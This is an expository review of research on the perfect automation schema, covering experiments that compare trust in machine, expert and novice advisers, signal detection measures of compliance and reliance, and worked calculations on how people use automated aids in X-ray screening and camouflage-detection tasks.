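# The perfect automation schema and experiments with expert, novice and automated-aid labels

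## What is the perfect automation schema, and how can a label test it?

Psychologists have proposed that people hold a perfect automation schema, a belief that machines perform almost without error while people make occasional mistakes. To test for it, they run experiments roughly like this one. Three participants see the same X-ray image of a packed bag that may contain a knife, with the word "target" beside it. The experimenter has told one participant that the word comes from a machine that scans each bag, another that it comes from an expert screener, and the third that it comes from a novice. Each participant then decides whether the bag contains a weapon. If the groups given these three labels decide differently across many people and bags, the difference should come from their beliefs about machines, experts and novices, since everything else they saw was the same.

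The question arose because researchers had seen some operators make errors by following poor automated aids and others make errors by ignoring good ones.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), gave these mistakes the names still used today. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is its neglect or underuse. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, defined both terms by what a rational decision maker would do. Disuse is failing to follow an aid when following it would raise a person's gains or cut her losses, and misuse is following it when ignoring it would serve her better. The right choice depends on the person's own accuracy as well as the aid's. Suppose an aid judges 75 bags in 100 correctly, and a screener must either always follow it or always rely on her own judgment. She should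 follow it if she would get 65 right alone, but not if she would get 90. Dzindolet and colleagues also defined the terms in a way that can be measured. Misuse is the probability that a person errs on a trial where the aid is wrong, and disuse is the probability that she errs on a trial where the aid is right.

Their opening example is the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed in part of the code for a navigation beacon, and the flight management computer listed the possible matches. The first was the beacon at Bogotá, far behind the aircraft. The crew selected it, and the aircraft began to turn toward Bogotá and flew into a mountain.

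Disuse often has a more mundane cause. Parasuraman and Riley traced much of it to false alarms that occur because designers did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a scanner flags 95 per cent of weapons and 5 per cent of harmless bags, at a checkpoint where one bag in a thousand holds a weapon. It will flag about fifty harmless bags for every weapon it finds. A screener can learn to ignore these alarms from her experience with this scanner, without any belief about machines in general. Disuse by itself is therefore weak evidence for a perfect automation schema.

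The schema was attractive because one belief might produce both misuse and disuse of automation. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) sorted the causes of these mistakes into recognition errors (the operator does not notice that she has a choice), appraisal errors (she misjudges the value of the aid or of her own effort) and action errors (she knowingly takes the worse option). The schema would cause appraisal errors in both directions. A person who expects near-perfection from a mediocre aid will follow it too readily at first. Once she has seen it make a mistake, she may underrate it and stop using it. The same research group introduced the schema in 2002, in an experiment in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs.

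### Three claims under one name

In psychology, a schema is organised knowledge about a kind of thing, built up from past encounters, that shapes what a person expects and does in the next one. Someone with a schema for restaurants will wait for a menu in a restaurant she has never entered. HindSight's *Human Performance in the Spotlight*, a winter 2022–2023 article on decision-making in aviation, presents the idea as a loop, the perceptual cycle model, in which the schema directs a person's actions, the actions bring in information about the world, and that information modifies the schema. A pilot's schema for an autopilot draws on training, operational experience and what other pilots have passed on. Banks, Plant and Stanton use the same model in *Driver error or designer error* to examine the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016.

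An autopilot schema of that sort concerns a system the operator knows. The perfect automation schema is meant to cover machines as a class, so people should apply it even to an aid they have never used, and it should be detectable before the aid gives any advice.

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, give the usual account of the perfect automation schema, in which people expect more of a technical aid than of a human and so initially trust it more. If the aid fails, their trust in it drops below the level they would give a human. The proposed reason is that people know they make mistakes themselves but expect machines to work perfectly.

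This is really three claims:

1. High expectation: before using a machine, people expect very high accuracy from it.
2. Human comparison: they expect less from a human who does the same job.
3. Error cost: an error therefore damages trust in a machine more than it damages trust in a human.

The schema has three parts: people expect automation to be nearly perfect, they expect it to do better than a human, and they lose trust in it when it errs. Any of these can fail while the others hold. A participant who expects a scanner to judge 80 bags in 100 correctly, and a human 70, favours the machine but doesn't expect perfection. Someone who expects 98 from both has high expectations of the machine but doesn't think it is better than the human. And a person who expects 98 from the machine and 80 from the human may blame the machine's first mistake on an unusual bag and trust it as much as before.

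The claim about errors also has a weaker and a stronger version. Suppose that after an error, trust in the machine falls from 90 to 75 out of 100, and trust in the human falls from 70 to 65. Trust in the machine has fallen three times as much but is still higher. This result would satisfy the claim as listed above, but not the stronger version given by Rieger and colleagues, which requires trust in the machine to end up below trust in the human.

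A simple calculation suggests that high expectations alone don't make people lose more confidence after an error. Suppose a participant's opinion of the machine carries as much weight as 100 remembered cases, 99 of them correct, and her opinion of the human as much as 100 cases, 80 of them correct. If each then makes one error, her estimate of the machine's accuracy falls from 99 per cent to 99 in 101, or about 98 per cent. Her estimate of the human's accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 80 in 101, or about 79 per cent. She loses roughly one percentage point of confidence in each.

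A collapse also requires an all-or-none belief, which is the belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a new questionnaire, distinguishes such beliefs from high expectations. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the machine is perfect and a 10 per cent chance that it is broken, and that a broken machine is right half the time. She starts out expecting 95 per cent accuracy, less than the participant in the last example. But a single error rules out the perfect machine, so her estimate falls to 50 per cent. The size of the fall depends more on the kind of expectation she holds than on how high it is.

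Authors do not always mean the same thing by the perfect automation schema, so its claims need to be kept separate. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes the schema as a tendency to see automation as infallible, which covers only high expectations. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (2015) starts from the hypothesis that people who hold the schema more strongly lose more trust after an error. This hypothesis compares people with one another, and it could be true even if people on average lost no more trust in machines than in humans. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) uses an expectation of flawless performance to explain why people underestimate good but imperfect aids.

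The glossary entry *Imperfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines a rival pattern in which people trust AI-based support less than human support both before and after a failure, and trust falls and recovers in the same way for both. This pattern would be direct evidence against the claim that errors reduce trust in automation more than trust in humans. It would be less direct evidence against the claim that people expect automation to be more accurate than humans, since they might trust a human more for other reasons, such as a human's ability to answer for a mistake.

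### Changing the label and nothing else

The experimenter writes one script of advice in advance, marking each bag "target" or "no target" and placing mistakes at fixed points. Every participant gets the same script, and only the description of where the advice comes from changes. Participants are assigned to labels at random, which evens out differences in eyesight and diligence, so the remaining difference between the groups is the effect of the label. Comparing a real scanner with a real screener would not isolate this effect, because the two would err on different bags. A machine might miss a knife that any person would spot, and participants who then stopped trusting it could be reacting to how stupid the error was rather than to the fact that a machine made it.

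The label directly tests whether people expect more from a machine than from a human, but it is a weaker test of whether they expect the machine to be nearly perfect. Participants who follow the "machine" more often than the "human" may expect 99 per cent accuracy from the machine and 80 per cent from the human, or 75 and 70, and their choices alone don't show which. To find out, researchers have to ask participants for these estimates before the first trial.

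Error cost needs something more again, namely participants who see no error. Rieger and colleagues built this in: half of their participants met one obviously wrong recommendation from their adviser, and the other half met only correct ones. The claim then concerns a difference between two differences. Write T for average trust:

(T machine, no error − T machine, error) > (T human, no error − T human, error)

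Without the error-free groups or a trust rating from before the error, low trust in the machine at the end of a session could mean either that trust fell a long way or that it was low from the start.

Participants may not believe a label, however the script is written. Rieger and colleagues concede that nobody can know how far their participants believed the labels, and add that earlier experiments share the problem. This makes null results especially hard to interpret. If the "machine" and "human" groups behave alike, people may expect the same from both, or they may not have believed the description of the expert.

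The comparison also depends on which human the label describes. A participant told only that her adviser is "another person" has to guess how expert that person is, and will think differently of a customs officer than of a student who has just started the task. The expertise that a description attributes to a source is called its pedigree. Madhavan's (2005) University of Illinois dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, names pedigree in its title as a factor alongside source. If an experiment compares a machine only with a novice, any advantage for the machine may reflect a low opinion of novices. A full design would include an expert human, a novice human, an expert machine and a novice machine, though the experimenter would have to decide what a novice machine could be. *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, by Rieger, Kugler and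 colleagues, used a simpler set of labels (AI, expert and novice) for a simulated medical X-ray task. With these labels, machines could rank above novices and below experts without contradiction.

### One adviser or two

In most of the designs described so far, each participant has a single adviser and never sees the alternative, so a wish to appear consistent between sources can't influence her answers. But she also judges the adviser by her own standard. A rating of seven out of ten may mean "good, for a novice" when the adviser is a novice, and a less favorable judgment when it is a machine.

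In a dual-adviser task, the same person receives advice from both sources. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn (2016), in *In Automation We Trust*, studied the case where an automated aid and a human aid make conflicting suggestions and the participant must choose between them. This reduces the yardstick problem, because the participant compares the two sources directly. But the measure is purely relative. Following the machine also means rejecting the human, so that choice could come from great faith in machines or from mild distrust of people. Participants can also infer from the disagreement that at least one source is wrong, even without feedback, while participants with one adviser get no such hint.

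The experimenter must also decide what to tell participants about each source's accuracy. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could take recommendations from an algorithm or a human, and knew that the two were equally accurate. This is a sensible way to isolate a preference for one source, but it would be unsuitable for testing the schema, because there the experimenter is studying beliefs about accuracy.

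### Dependence and trust

Dependence is the general word for following an aid's advice. It includes compliance, which is acting on a report that a target is present, and reliance, which is acting on a report that no target is present. Many authors use "reliance" for both, as Parasuraman and Riley do when they define misuse as overreliance.

*The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics* notes that some researchers have defined trust as the behaviour itself, while others hold that trust may guide behaviour without fully determining it. The second view requires two measures. Trust attitude is what people say about a source, usually on a rating scale. Trust behaviour is how far they follow its advice, or how seldom they check it. Rieger and colleagues treat the two as separate outcomes in their X-ray experiment. The two could differ. A screener may think highly of a machine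 and still open the bag because that takes thirty seconds. She may also think poorly of the machine but still follow its advice when the image is blurred and she has no way to check.

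## How is dependence on an aid measured in a detection task?

A screener who answers "weapon" after her aid reports a target may have followed the aid or seen the weapon herself. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how well she detects weapons without the aid and how much evidence she normally needs before she answers "weapon". They can calculate a number for each using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence.

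Every trial in a detection task either contains a target or doesn't, and the observer answers "present" or "absent", so there are four possible outcomes. When there is a target, "present" is a hit and "absent" is a miss. When there isn't, "present" is a false alarm and "absent" is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of target trials on which the observer answers "present". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of target-free trials on which she does.

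The theory treats her impression of each image as a single number, x, for the strength of the evidence that a target is there. Target-free images give values of x that scatter in a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Images with a target give a second bell curve of the same width around a higher value, d'. The curves overlap, so some harmless bags look more suspicious than some dangerous ones. The distance d' is the observer's sensitivity. Her criterion is the value of x above which she answers "present". Nobody can observe x directly, but researchers can recover both quantities from the two rates:

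d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, and c is the criterion measured from the midpoint between the two curves. A negative c means she answers "present" readily.

Suppose one screener catches 84 per cent of weapons and stops 16 per cent of harmless bags, while another catches 93 per cent and stops 31 per cent. Both are about equally good at telling the bags apart (d' is about 2), but the second has a lower criterion (c is about −0.5, against 0 for the first). An aid can change either d' or c. If it only makes people answer "present" more often, they will catch more weapons without getting better at telling which bags contain them.

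### Compliance and reliance

The distinction between compliance with "present" reports and reliance on "absent" ones goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001). Students made visual judgments in a simulated production task with the help of a warning light whose validity differed between conditions. They partly adjusted to this validity, but until the end of the experiment they kept responding to warnings that had none. People can therefore depend on a source that deserves no trust, which is one reason to be cautious about inferring beliefs from behaviour. Meyer first proposed compliance and reliance as two possible dimensions of trust, but his later paper *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* describes them as two forms of response.

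Reliance and compliance can differ for good reason. For example, an aid might flag 99 per cent of targets and 20 per cent of harmless images in a task where half the images contain a target. About 99 per cent of its "absent" reports would then be correct, but only about 83 per cent of its "present" reports. A sensible user would rely on the "absent" reports almost completely and comply with the "present" reports more cautiously. A single score for dependence would not show this difference.

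In the baggage-screening experiment *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues used the standard percentage measures. Compliance was the percentage of the aid's "target present" reports after which the participant also answered "present". Reliance was the percentage of its "target absent" reports after which the participant also answered "absent".

These percentages count agreement, and people will often agree with a good aid even if they never look at it. A screener with a d' of 1.5 and no bias is right on about 77 per cent of images. If half the images contain a target and she ignores her aid, she will still agree with about 74 per cent of the "present" reports from an aid that is 93 per cent accurate, and with about 65 per cent of those from an aid that is 77 per cent accurate. The nine-point gap is due entirely to the difference in the aids' accuracy.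 This problem does not arise in a well-run label experiment, where every group sees the same reports on the same images, but it does affect comparisons of compliance across aids of different quality.

### The contingent criterion model

Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model, proposed in 1985, became the usual account of how people combine an aid's yes-or-no report with their own view. The aid reports first. The observer then lowers her criterion if the report is "present", so that she needs less evidence to agree, and raises it if the report is "absent". She still looks at the image and can overrule the aid if the image is very clear.

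How far should she move? If targets and non-targets are equally common and both kinds of error cost the same, she should answer "present" whenever a target is more likely than not, given both the image and the report. Her own evidence favours a target by a factor of exp(d'x − d'²/2). The aid's "present" report favours it by a factor L, the likelihood ratio, which is the aid's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. If the aid's errors are independent of hers, she can multiply the two factors, and she should answer "present" when the product exceeds 1. Solving for x gives the rule:

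Answer "present" if x > d'/2 − ln(L)/d'

Without an aid, L is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the criterion is at the midpoint, d'/2. A believable "present" report raises L and lowers the criterion. After an "absent" report, the relevant ratio is below 1, so its logarithm is negative and the criterion rises. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a 2025 paper on the use of diagnostic aids, states the same rule using the probability of a target after each report. This version also covers tasks where targets are rare.

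A calculation made for this report shows how much the expected accuracy of the aid matters. In it, two observers each have a d' of 1.5 and use an aid that misses targets as often as it raises false alarms. One believes that the aid is 93 per cent accurate and the other that it is 77 per cent accurate. These figures are close to what participants in an early experiment expected of an automated aid and a human aid respectively.

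| After a "present" report | Believed 93% accurate | Believed 77% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio L | 93/7 = 13.3 | 77/23 = 3.3 |
| Optimal criterion on x | 0.75 − 1.72 = −0.97 | 0.75 − 0.81 = −0.06 |
| Share of the aid's false alarms she should accept | about 83% | about 52% |
| Share of its correct "present" reports she should accept | about 99% | about 94% |

The table does not include the aid's true accuracy. Two groups could see identical advice, and the group that expected higher accuracy would follow the aid's false alarms 31 percentage points more often. Members of both groups would be acting rationally given their beliefs, and none would believe the aid was perfect. Someone who believed it was perfect would have an infinite L and accept every false alarm, however innocent the image looked. Someone who expected 99 per cent accuracy would accept about 99 per cent of false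 alarms.

The observer's own skill matters just as much. If her d' is 3 instead of 1.5 and she still believes the aid is right 93 per cent of the time, she should accept only about 26 per cent of its false alarms. A high rate of following bad advice may therefore mean that the task was hard. Experimenters need to measure unaided sensitivity before they infer what an observer expects of an aid from how much she depends on it.

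### Errors when the aid is wrong and when it is right

Dzindolet and colleagues measured misuse (errors when the aid is wrong) and disuse (errors when it is right) in a task with about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, half of which showed a soldier in some degree of camouflage. Each slide stayed on the screen for about three quarters of a second. An automated "contrast detector" then showed a red circle for "present" or a green one for "absent", and the participant answered with no time limit. The detector was 60, 75 or 90 per cent accurate, depending on the participant's group, and the experimenters told participants the figure for their group.

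Participants erred on 27 per cent of the trials where the detector was wrong and on 13 per cent of those where it was right. They erred more often when the detector was wrong at each of the three levels of accuracy, and Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people were more likely to misuse the aid than to disuse it.

Anyone who gives an aid any weight, even a perfectly rational user, will err more often when it is wrong, so that conclusion does not follow from the inequality. The ideal observer in the table who correctly believes that her aid is 93 per cent accurate will err on about 83 per cent of the trials where it is wrong and on less than 1 per cent of those where it is right. By the conditional measure she looks like an extreme case of misuse, yet any other policy would lead to more errors in total. Even with an aid that is right only 60 per cent of the time, an ideal observer with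 a d' of 1.5 would err on about 32 per cent of aid-wrong trials and 15 per cent of aid-right trials. The two rates are equal for someone who ignores the aid, provided the aid's mistakes fall on images of ordinary difficulty. If they fall on the hard images, that person will also err more often when the aid is wrong.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much weight participants gave the detector. In the contingent criterion model with symmetric errors, error rates of 27 and 13 per cent imply a d' of about 1.7 and a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. That ratio would be appropriate for an aid with an accuracy of about 61 per cent, but the real detectors averaged 75 per cent. The estimate is crude because it treats three groups of participants as a single observer, but it suggests that they underused the detector, the opposite of the original interpretation.

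Raw counts give a different impression again. If the same two rates held for the 90 per cent detector over 200 slides, a participant would make about five errors on the 20 slides the detector got wrong and about 23 on the 180 it got right.

A separate set of studies by the same group measured dependence more cleanly. The participant saw the detector's report only after she had answered and rated her confidence, so it could not influence either. At the end she chose whether her own answers or the detector's would earn her cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among the participants who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81 per cent still chose their own answers, which is clear disuse. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one of these experiments explained their choice by writing that they trusted the detector less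 than themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets of results to timing, arguing that people rely on a report that arrives before they have decided. That may be right, but timing is confounded with the change from judging each slide to making a single choice at the end, and the evidence for misuse in the first set was weak.

### How well people use a 93 per cent aid

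A better benchmark is the performance a person could have reached with the aid, given her own sensitivity. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments that make this comparison. Participants played geologists who sorted a fictional mineral into orange and blue strains. Each sample was a square of random dots in which every pixel had a 52 per cent chance of taking the dominant colour, which made the task difficult but possible. The aid supposedly tested the sample's chemistry. Participants were told, correctly, that it was 93 per cent accurate, which corresponds to a d' of 3, and that they were free to disagree with it.

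Participants did 100 trials alone and 100 with the aid, after practising both, and learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the first experiment, the aid gave a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it gave only the colour. The third was the same as the first, except that participants gained points for correct answers and lost points for errors. The analysis covered 108 people, 36 in each experiment.

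The aid raised accuracy, averaged over the two colours, from about 84 per cent to about 90. But participants would have scored 93 per cent by copying the aid without looking at the samples. An ideal user with the same sensitivity (a d' of about 2) would have reached about 95 per cent, according to the contingent criterion formula.

Bartlett and McCarley compared the aided scores with those predicted by seven rules for combining two opinions. The last column gives each rule's predicted d' minus the d' that people achieved, pooled over the three experiments.

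| Rule | What the person does | Predicted minus achieved d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages her evidence with the aid's, weighting each by its sensitivity | 1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the two with equal weights | 0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts her criterion by the ideal amount after each report | 0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no" only if she and the aid both say "no" | 0.46 |
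| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever of the two is more sensitive | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | When they disagree, follows the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | When they disagree, follows the aid half the time | −0.27 |

Participants outperformed only the coin-flip strategy. Probability matching came closest to their scores, but Bartlett and McCarley doubt that anyone used it, because it predicts much larger shifts in criterion than they observed. The strength ratings made no detectable difference, since the aid raised d' by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with ratings and by 0.55 in the one without. There was little sign that participants followed the simple rule of deferring to the aid when its rating was high and trusting themselves when it was low.

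Participants' criteria moved in the right direction, but too little. In the fitted contingent criterion model, c averaged −0.54 after one report and 0.60 after the other, where the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. Under the optimal rule, shifts of that size would suit an aid that was roughly 77 or 78 per cent accurate. Participants had read that the aid was 93 per cent accurate and had then watched it perform at about that level. They may have believed the figure and still moved their criteria too little, since people in detection tasks generally adjust less than they should when targets become more common or when payoffs change. This "sluggish" adjustment makes it hard to infer people's expectations of an aid from their dependence on it, because the same behaviour could come from a low opinion of the aid or from a high opinion that they only partly acted on.

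Another model fitted the choices almost equally well. It assumes that when people disagree with the aid, they defer to it with some fixed probability, however clear the image is. In the best fit, these probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across participants, as if people had nothing in common in how they used the aid. Bartlett and McCarley found that implausible and leaned towards sluggish criterion shifts. In *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) later had people judge numerical readings at two levels of difficulty. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people shift their criterion on some trials and defer to the aid on others. An average compliance rate can therefore mask two different ways of using advice.

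Performance was worse still in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), in which participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without an aid that was 93 per cent accurate. Aided performance was closest to that predicted by the coin-flip rule, the least efficient of the rules compared. Three experiments varied when the aid's report appeared, how certain participants could be about the target and how common targets were, and all three gave similar results. These results suggest that weak dependence on an aid is normal in such tasks, and several of the label experiments also use X-ray images.

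More reliable aids do not bring people closer to ideal use of them. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were 60, 85 and 96 per cent accurate. The two better aids improved people's discrimination and the worst did not, but people came close to the ideal only with the worst, which an ideal user would give little attention. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the same pattern with 127 participants while also varying the difficulty of the task. Aided performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had most to gain from the aid.

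A recent result looks more favourable to human users. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gave graduate students aids with accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 per cent for a simulated subway checkpoint. With plain "Danger" and "Safe" messages, the students' d' exceeded that of the aid alone by about 70, 41 and 11 per cent respectively. When the messages also distinguished confident from doubtful reports, students with the 90 per cent aid did worse than the aid alone (d' of 1.87 against 2.56). Only six people worked at each level of accuracy, and without an unaided condition there is no way to tell how close they came to their own optimum. Zhou also excluded a participant for scoring below the aid, on the ground that he had misunderstood or disregarded the instructions, although participants in the geologist experiments scored below the aid on average.

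Efficiency can also mean how much a person achieves for a given amount of mental effort. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* measured this with a capacity coefficient, a ratio of performance with the aid to performance without it, in a task where participants sorted shapes into two categories. Valid cues generally left this efficiency unchanged, although the aid did help people with difficult shapes. When trials with different levels of aid reliability came in random order, performance depended less on reliability and more on whether the individual cue was correct.

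None of the benchmarking experiments by Bartlett, McCarley and their colleagues gave the same advice under a human label, so their results cannot show that people are biased against machines in particular. Participants in the geologist task could see the aid's mistakes, and they may have underused it because their trust collapsed after those mistakes or because they adjust sluggishly to advice of any kind. McCarley (2020) reported in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that people working with an automated aid were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators, but a human partner differs from an on-screen aid in more than the label.

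## What did people expect of a machine and of a human before using either?

Researchers first proposed the perfect automation schema to explain a conflict between what students said about an aid and what they did with it. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. All three concerned the Fort Sill task, in which people search for camouflaged soldiers in slides of terrain. In one experiment, students estimated an aid's accuracy before seeing any of its advice. In the other two, students judged 200 slides and then chose whether to base their reward on their own answers or on the aid's. Dzindolet and colleagues had already described these studies in their 2001 Army report, which gives many of the figures.

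### Fourteen errors and forty-six

In the expectation experiment, half of the students read that they would see the contrast detector's decision on each of 200 slides before making their own. The other half read that they would see the previous participant's decision. The instructions warned both groups that their aid was not perfect. On average, students predicted that the detector would make 14.19 errors over the 200 trials and that the previous participant would make 46.17.

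Pure guessing would produce about 100 errors, so the students expected the detector to be right about 93 per cent of the time and the person about 77 per cent. If each aid's errors were split evenly between misses and false alarms, these figures would correspond to a d' of about 2.9 for the detector and 1.5 for the person, making the detector about twice as sensitive. Each student estimated only one aid, so the gap does not come from anyone deliberately ranking machines above people, and it is good evidence that students expected more of this machine than of this human.

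The same numbers give less support to the idea that people expect machines to be almost perfect. Bartlett and McCarley call an aid that is 93 per cent accurate "highly" reliable, which seems to describe what the students had in mind fairly, but such an aid errs about once in every 14 slides. A student who believed her own estimate should have thought the detector more likely than not to make an error in the first ten slides, and about 77 per cent likely to make one in the first 20. One error would not have contradicted her estimate, though a long run of them would.

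The average also doesn't show how many students expected no errors at all. It would be about 14 if every student predicted about 14 errors, but also if 86 students in 100 predicted none and the other 14 predicted 100, which is no better than guessing. The schema would describe nobody in the first case and most students in the second. Dzindolet and colleagues wrote that a bias toward automation leads "many people" to predict nearly perfect performance. To support that claim, they would need the spread of the estimates as well as the mean.

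The warning in the instructions may also have affected students' estimates. A student who believed that machines never err, and who also believed the experimenters, could not have answered zero. Without the warning, students might therefore have expected fewer than 14 errors from the detector. Alternatively, some may have taken "not perfect" as a hint that the detector was nearly perfect. The warning would have told them little about the human aid, because people already know that a fellow student makes mistakes. An experimenter could check this by leaving the warning out for some participants.

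### A fellow student as the human standard

The human in this comparison was a previous participant, probably another student with no special training who had seen each slide for less than a second. The machine was a tool for finding soldiers. In the companion experiment with the same detector, the experimenters described it as a computer routine written to help with the task, which scanned each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. The two labels therefore differed in implied expertise as well as in whether the source was human or machine.

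The students' estimate for the human may have been accurate. The error rates in the companion experiment imply a d' of roughly 1.7, at which a student working alone would judge about 80 per cent of slides correctly. This crude figure is close to the 77 per cent that students predicted. If it is right, they made a reasonable guess about how well a novice would do in a hard task, rather than holding an unfairly low opinion of people. They were more optimistic about a specialised tool.

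If the instructions had described the human as an Army scout with ten years' experience of spotting camouflage, students might have predicted 14 errors or fewer for the human too. They might also have predicted 46 errors for a detector that a first-year student had programmed over a weekend. Either result would suggest that the original gap came from a difference in expertise more than from a belief about machines. Later luggage-screening experiments therefore matched the expertise of the two sources.

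Expectations of machines may also depend on the period and the kind of machine. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledged that their result conflicted with earlier findings that people tend to begin with negative expectations of automation, and cited Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry (1973) as an example. A belief that changed so much in a generation could still be a schema, since schemas come from experience. But it would be a belief about the machines people know, so there would be no reason to expect the same result for every new device.

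An expert system is a program that applies rules drawn from the knowledge of human specialists. In *Persuasiveness of Expert Systems* (1998), Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga had already found that people with advice in front of them judged it to be more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system than when they thought it came from a human adviser. The advice and its arguments were the same in both cases, so the label must have produced the difference.

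A machine can be objective without being accurate. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too heavy gives the same reading whoever uses it, but that reading is always wrong. People might think a machine more objective than a human because it has nothing to gain from the answer, and still expect it to handle an unusual case badly. The experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues supports the idea that people attribute some virtues to machines more readily than to humans, but it does not show that they expect machines to make almost no errors.

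### Staking a reward on the aid

The two choice experiments used the coupon procedure described earlier, in which students saw the aid's decisions only after giving their own. Before choosing, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Afterwards, students explained their choice in writing.

Students preferred their own answers, whether the aid was a machine or a person. Even among those who had learned that their aid was far better than they were, 81 per cent chose their own answers. Dzindolet and colleagues also report results from Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck (1999), who told students that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials. Of these students, 67 per cent chose to ignore the aid.

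These choices are hard to explain by a false belief about the aid's accuracy. A student who had seen both totals knew which of the two had done better, unless she doubted the experimenters. Beck and colleagues would call it an action error if she knowingly chose the worse option, whereas the schema is supposed to cause appraisal errors.

That choice also cost very little. Suppose a student made 40 errors in 200 trials and an aid made 20. At 50 cents for each correct answer in ten random trials, she could expect $4.00 from her own answers and $4.50 from the aid's. If being paid for her own work was worth more than 50 cents to her, choosing her own answers was reasonable, whatever she thought of machines. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that larger rewards or penalties would reduce disuse, but they did not vary the stakes in these experiments.

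The written explanations suggest that many students cared about something other than the coupons. Among those who had learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71 per cent justified relying on themselves by saying that relying on the aid would not earn them more. They were right, and when accuracy is equal, neither choice counts as misuse or disuse. But relying on the aid would not have earned them less either, so this does not explain why they relied on themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that self-reliance gives an illusion of control, an idea they take from the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on people who behave illogically in order to feel in charge.

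Other students wrote that they had a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One said that being paid for her own performance seemed "more 'fair'", and another said that earnings should depend on the earner's performance. Students apparently felt worse about taking credit for another student's work than for a machine's. Of the students with a human aid, 24 (43.64 per cent) gave a moral reason, compared with 9 (16.67 per cent) of those with an automated aid. The percentages imply groups of 55 and 54, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

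Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were more likely to disuse the automated aid than the human one. This is surprising if moral scruples were the main reason for refusing an aid, because those scruples applied mainly to the human. Moral obligation can help explain why students generally preferred to rely on themselves, but something else must have counted against the machine strongly enough to outweigh it. Lost trust is an obvious candidate, since nearly a quarter of the students in one experiment wrote that they trusted the detector less than themselves. These explanations are imperfect evidence, though, because students wrote them after choosing and may have preferred a reason that sounded honourable.

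### How the schema entered the argument

Students said they favoured the automated aid over the human one, but when they had to act, they were more likely to disuse the automated aid. Dzindolet and colleagues proposed the perfect automation schema as an assumption that would explain this discrepancy. On this view, students lost trust in the automated aid because its mistakes violated their expectations, whereas a person's mistakes did not surprise them.

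High expectations alone would not produce this reversal if students revised their opinions in the ordinary way, because seeing the same errors from both sources should only bring their opinions of the two closer together. Suppose a student's initial opinion carries as much weight as 100 remembered cases, 93 of them correct if she thinks her aid is a machine and 77 if she thinks it is a human. After she watches the aid make 30 errors in 200 trials, her estimate of its accuracy becomes 263 in 300 (about 88 per cent) for a machine and 247 in 300 (about 82 per cent) for a human. The machine's lead shrinks from 16 points to 5 but does not disappear.

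For students to reject the machine more often than the human, they must be reacting to errors in some other way. One possibility is the all-or-none belief described earlier, that a single mistake shows the machine is broken. Another is that students judge an aid by whether it did better or worse than they expected. Thirty errors are about twice as many as students predicted for the detector but only about two thirds as many as they predicted for a person, so the same record would disappoint them if it came from a machine and pleasantly surprise them if it came from a human. If disappointment makes people reject an aid, they will reject the machine more often, even if nobody ever thought it was close to perfect.

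So the 2002 results could also come from students who expected a tool to perform moderately better than a fellow student, though not perfectly, and then felt let down. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling participants in advance to expect 30 errors from either aid. Neither aid should then disappoint them. If they still rejected the machine more often after seeing its 30 errors, it would be more plausible that they believe machines either work or do not work.

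The estimates of 14 and 46 errors came from students who had not used the aid, while the choices came from students in other experiments who had spent 200 trials with it, so comparing them does not show that any one student's trust fell. The measures also differ, because an estimate of errors is a judgment about accuracy, while a choice about coupons also involves fairness, control and pride. A more direct test would ask the same students for an estimate before the first slide and again after the last, and then offer them the choice.

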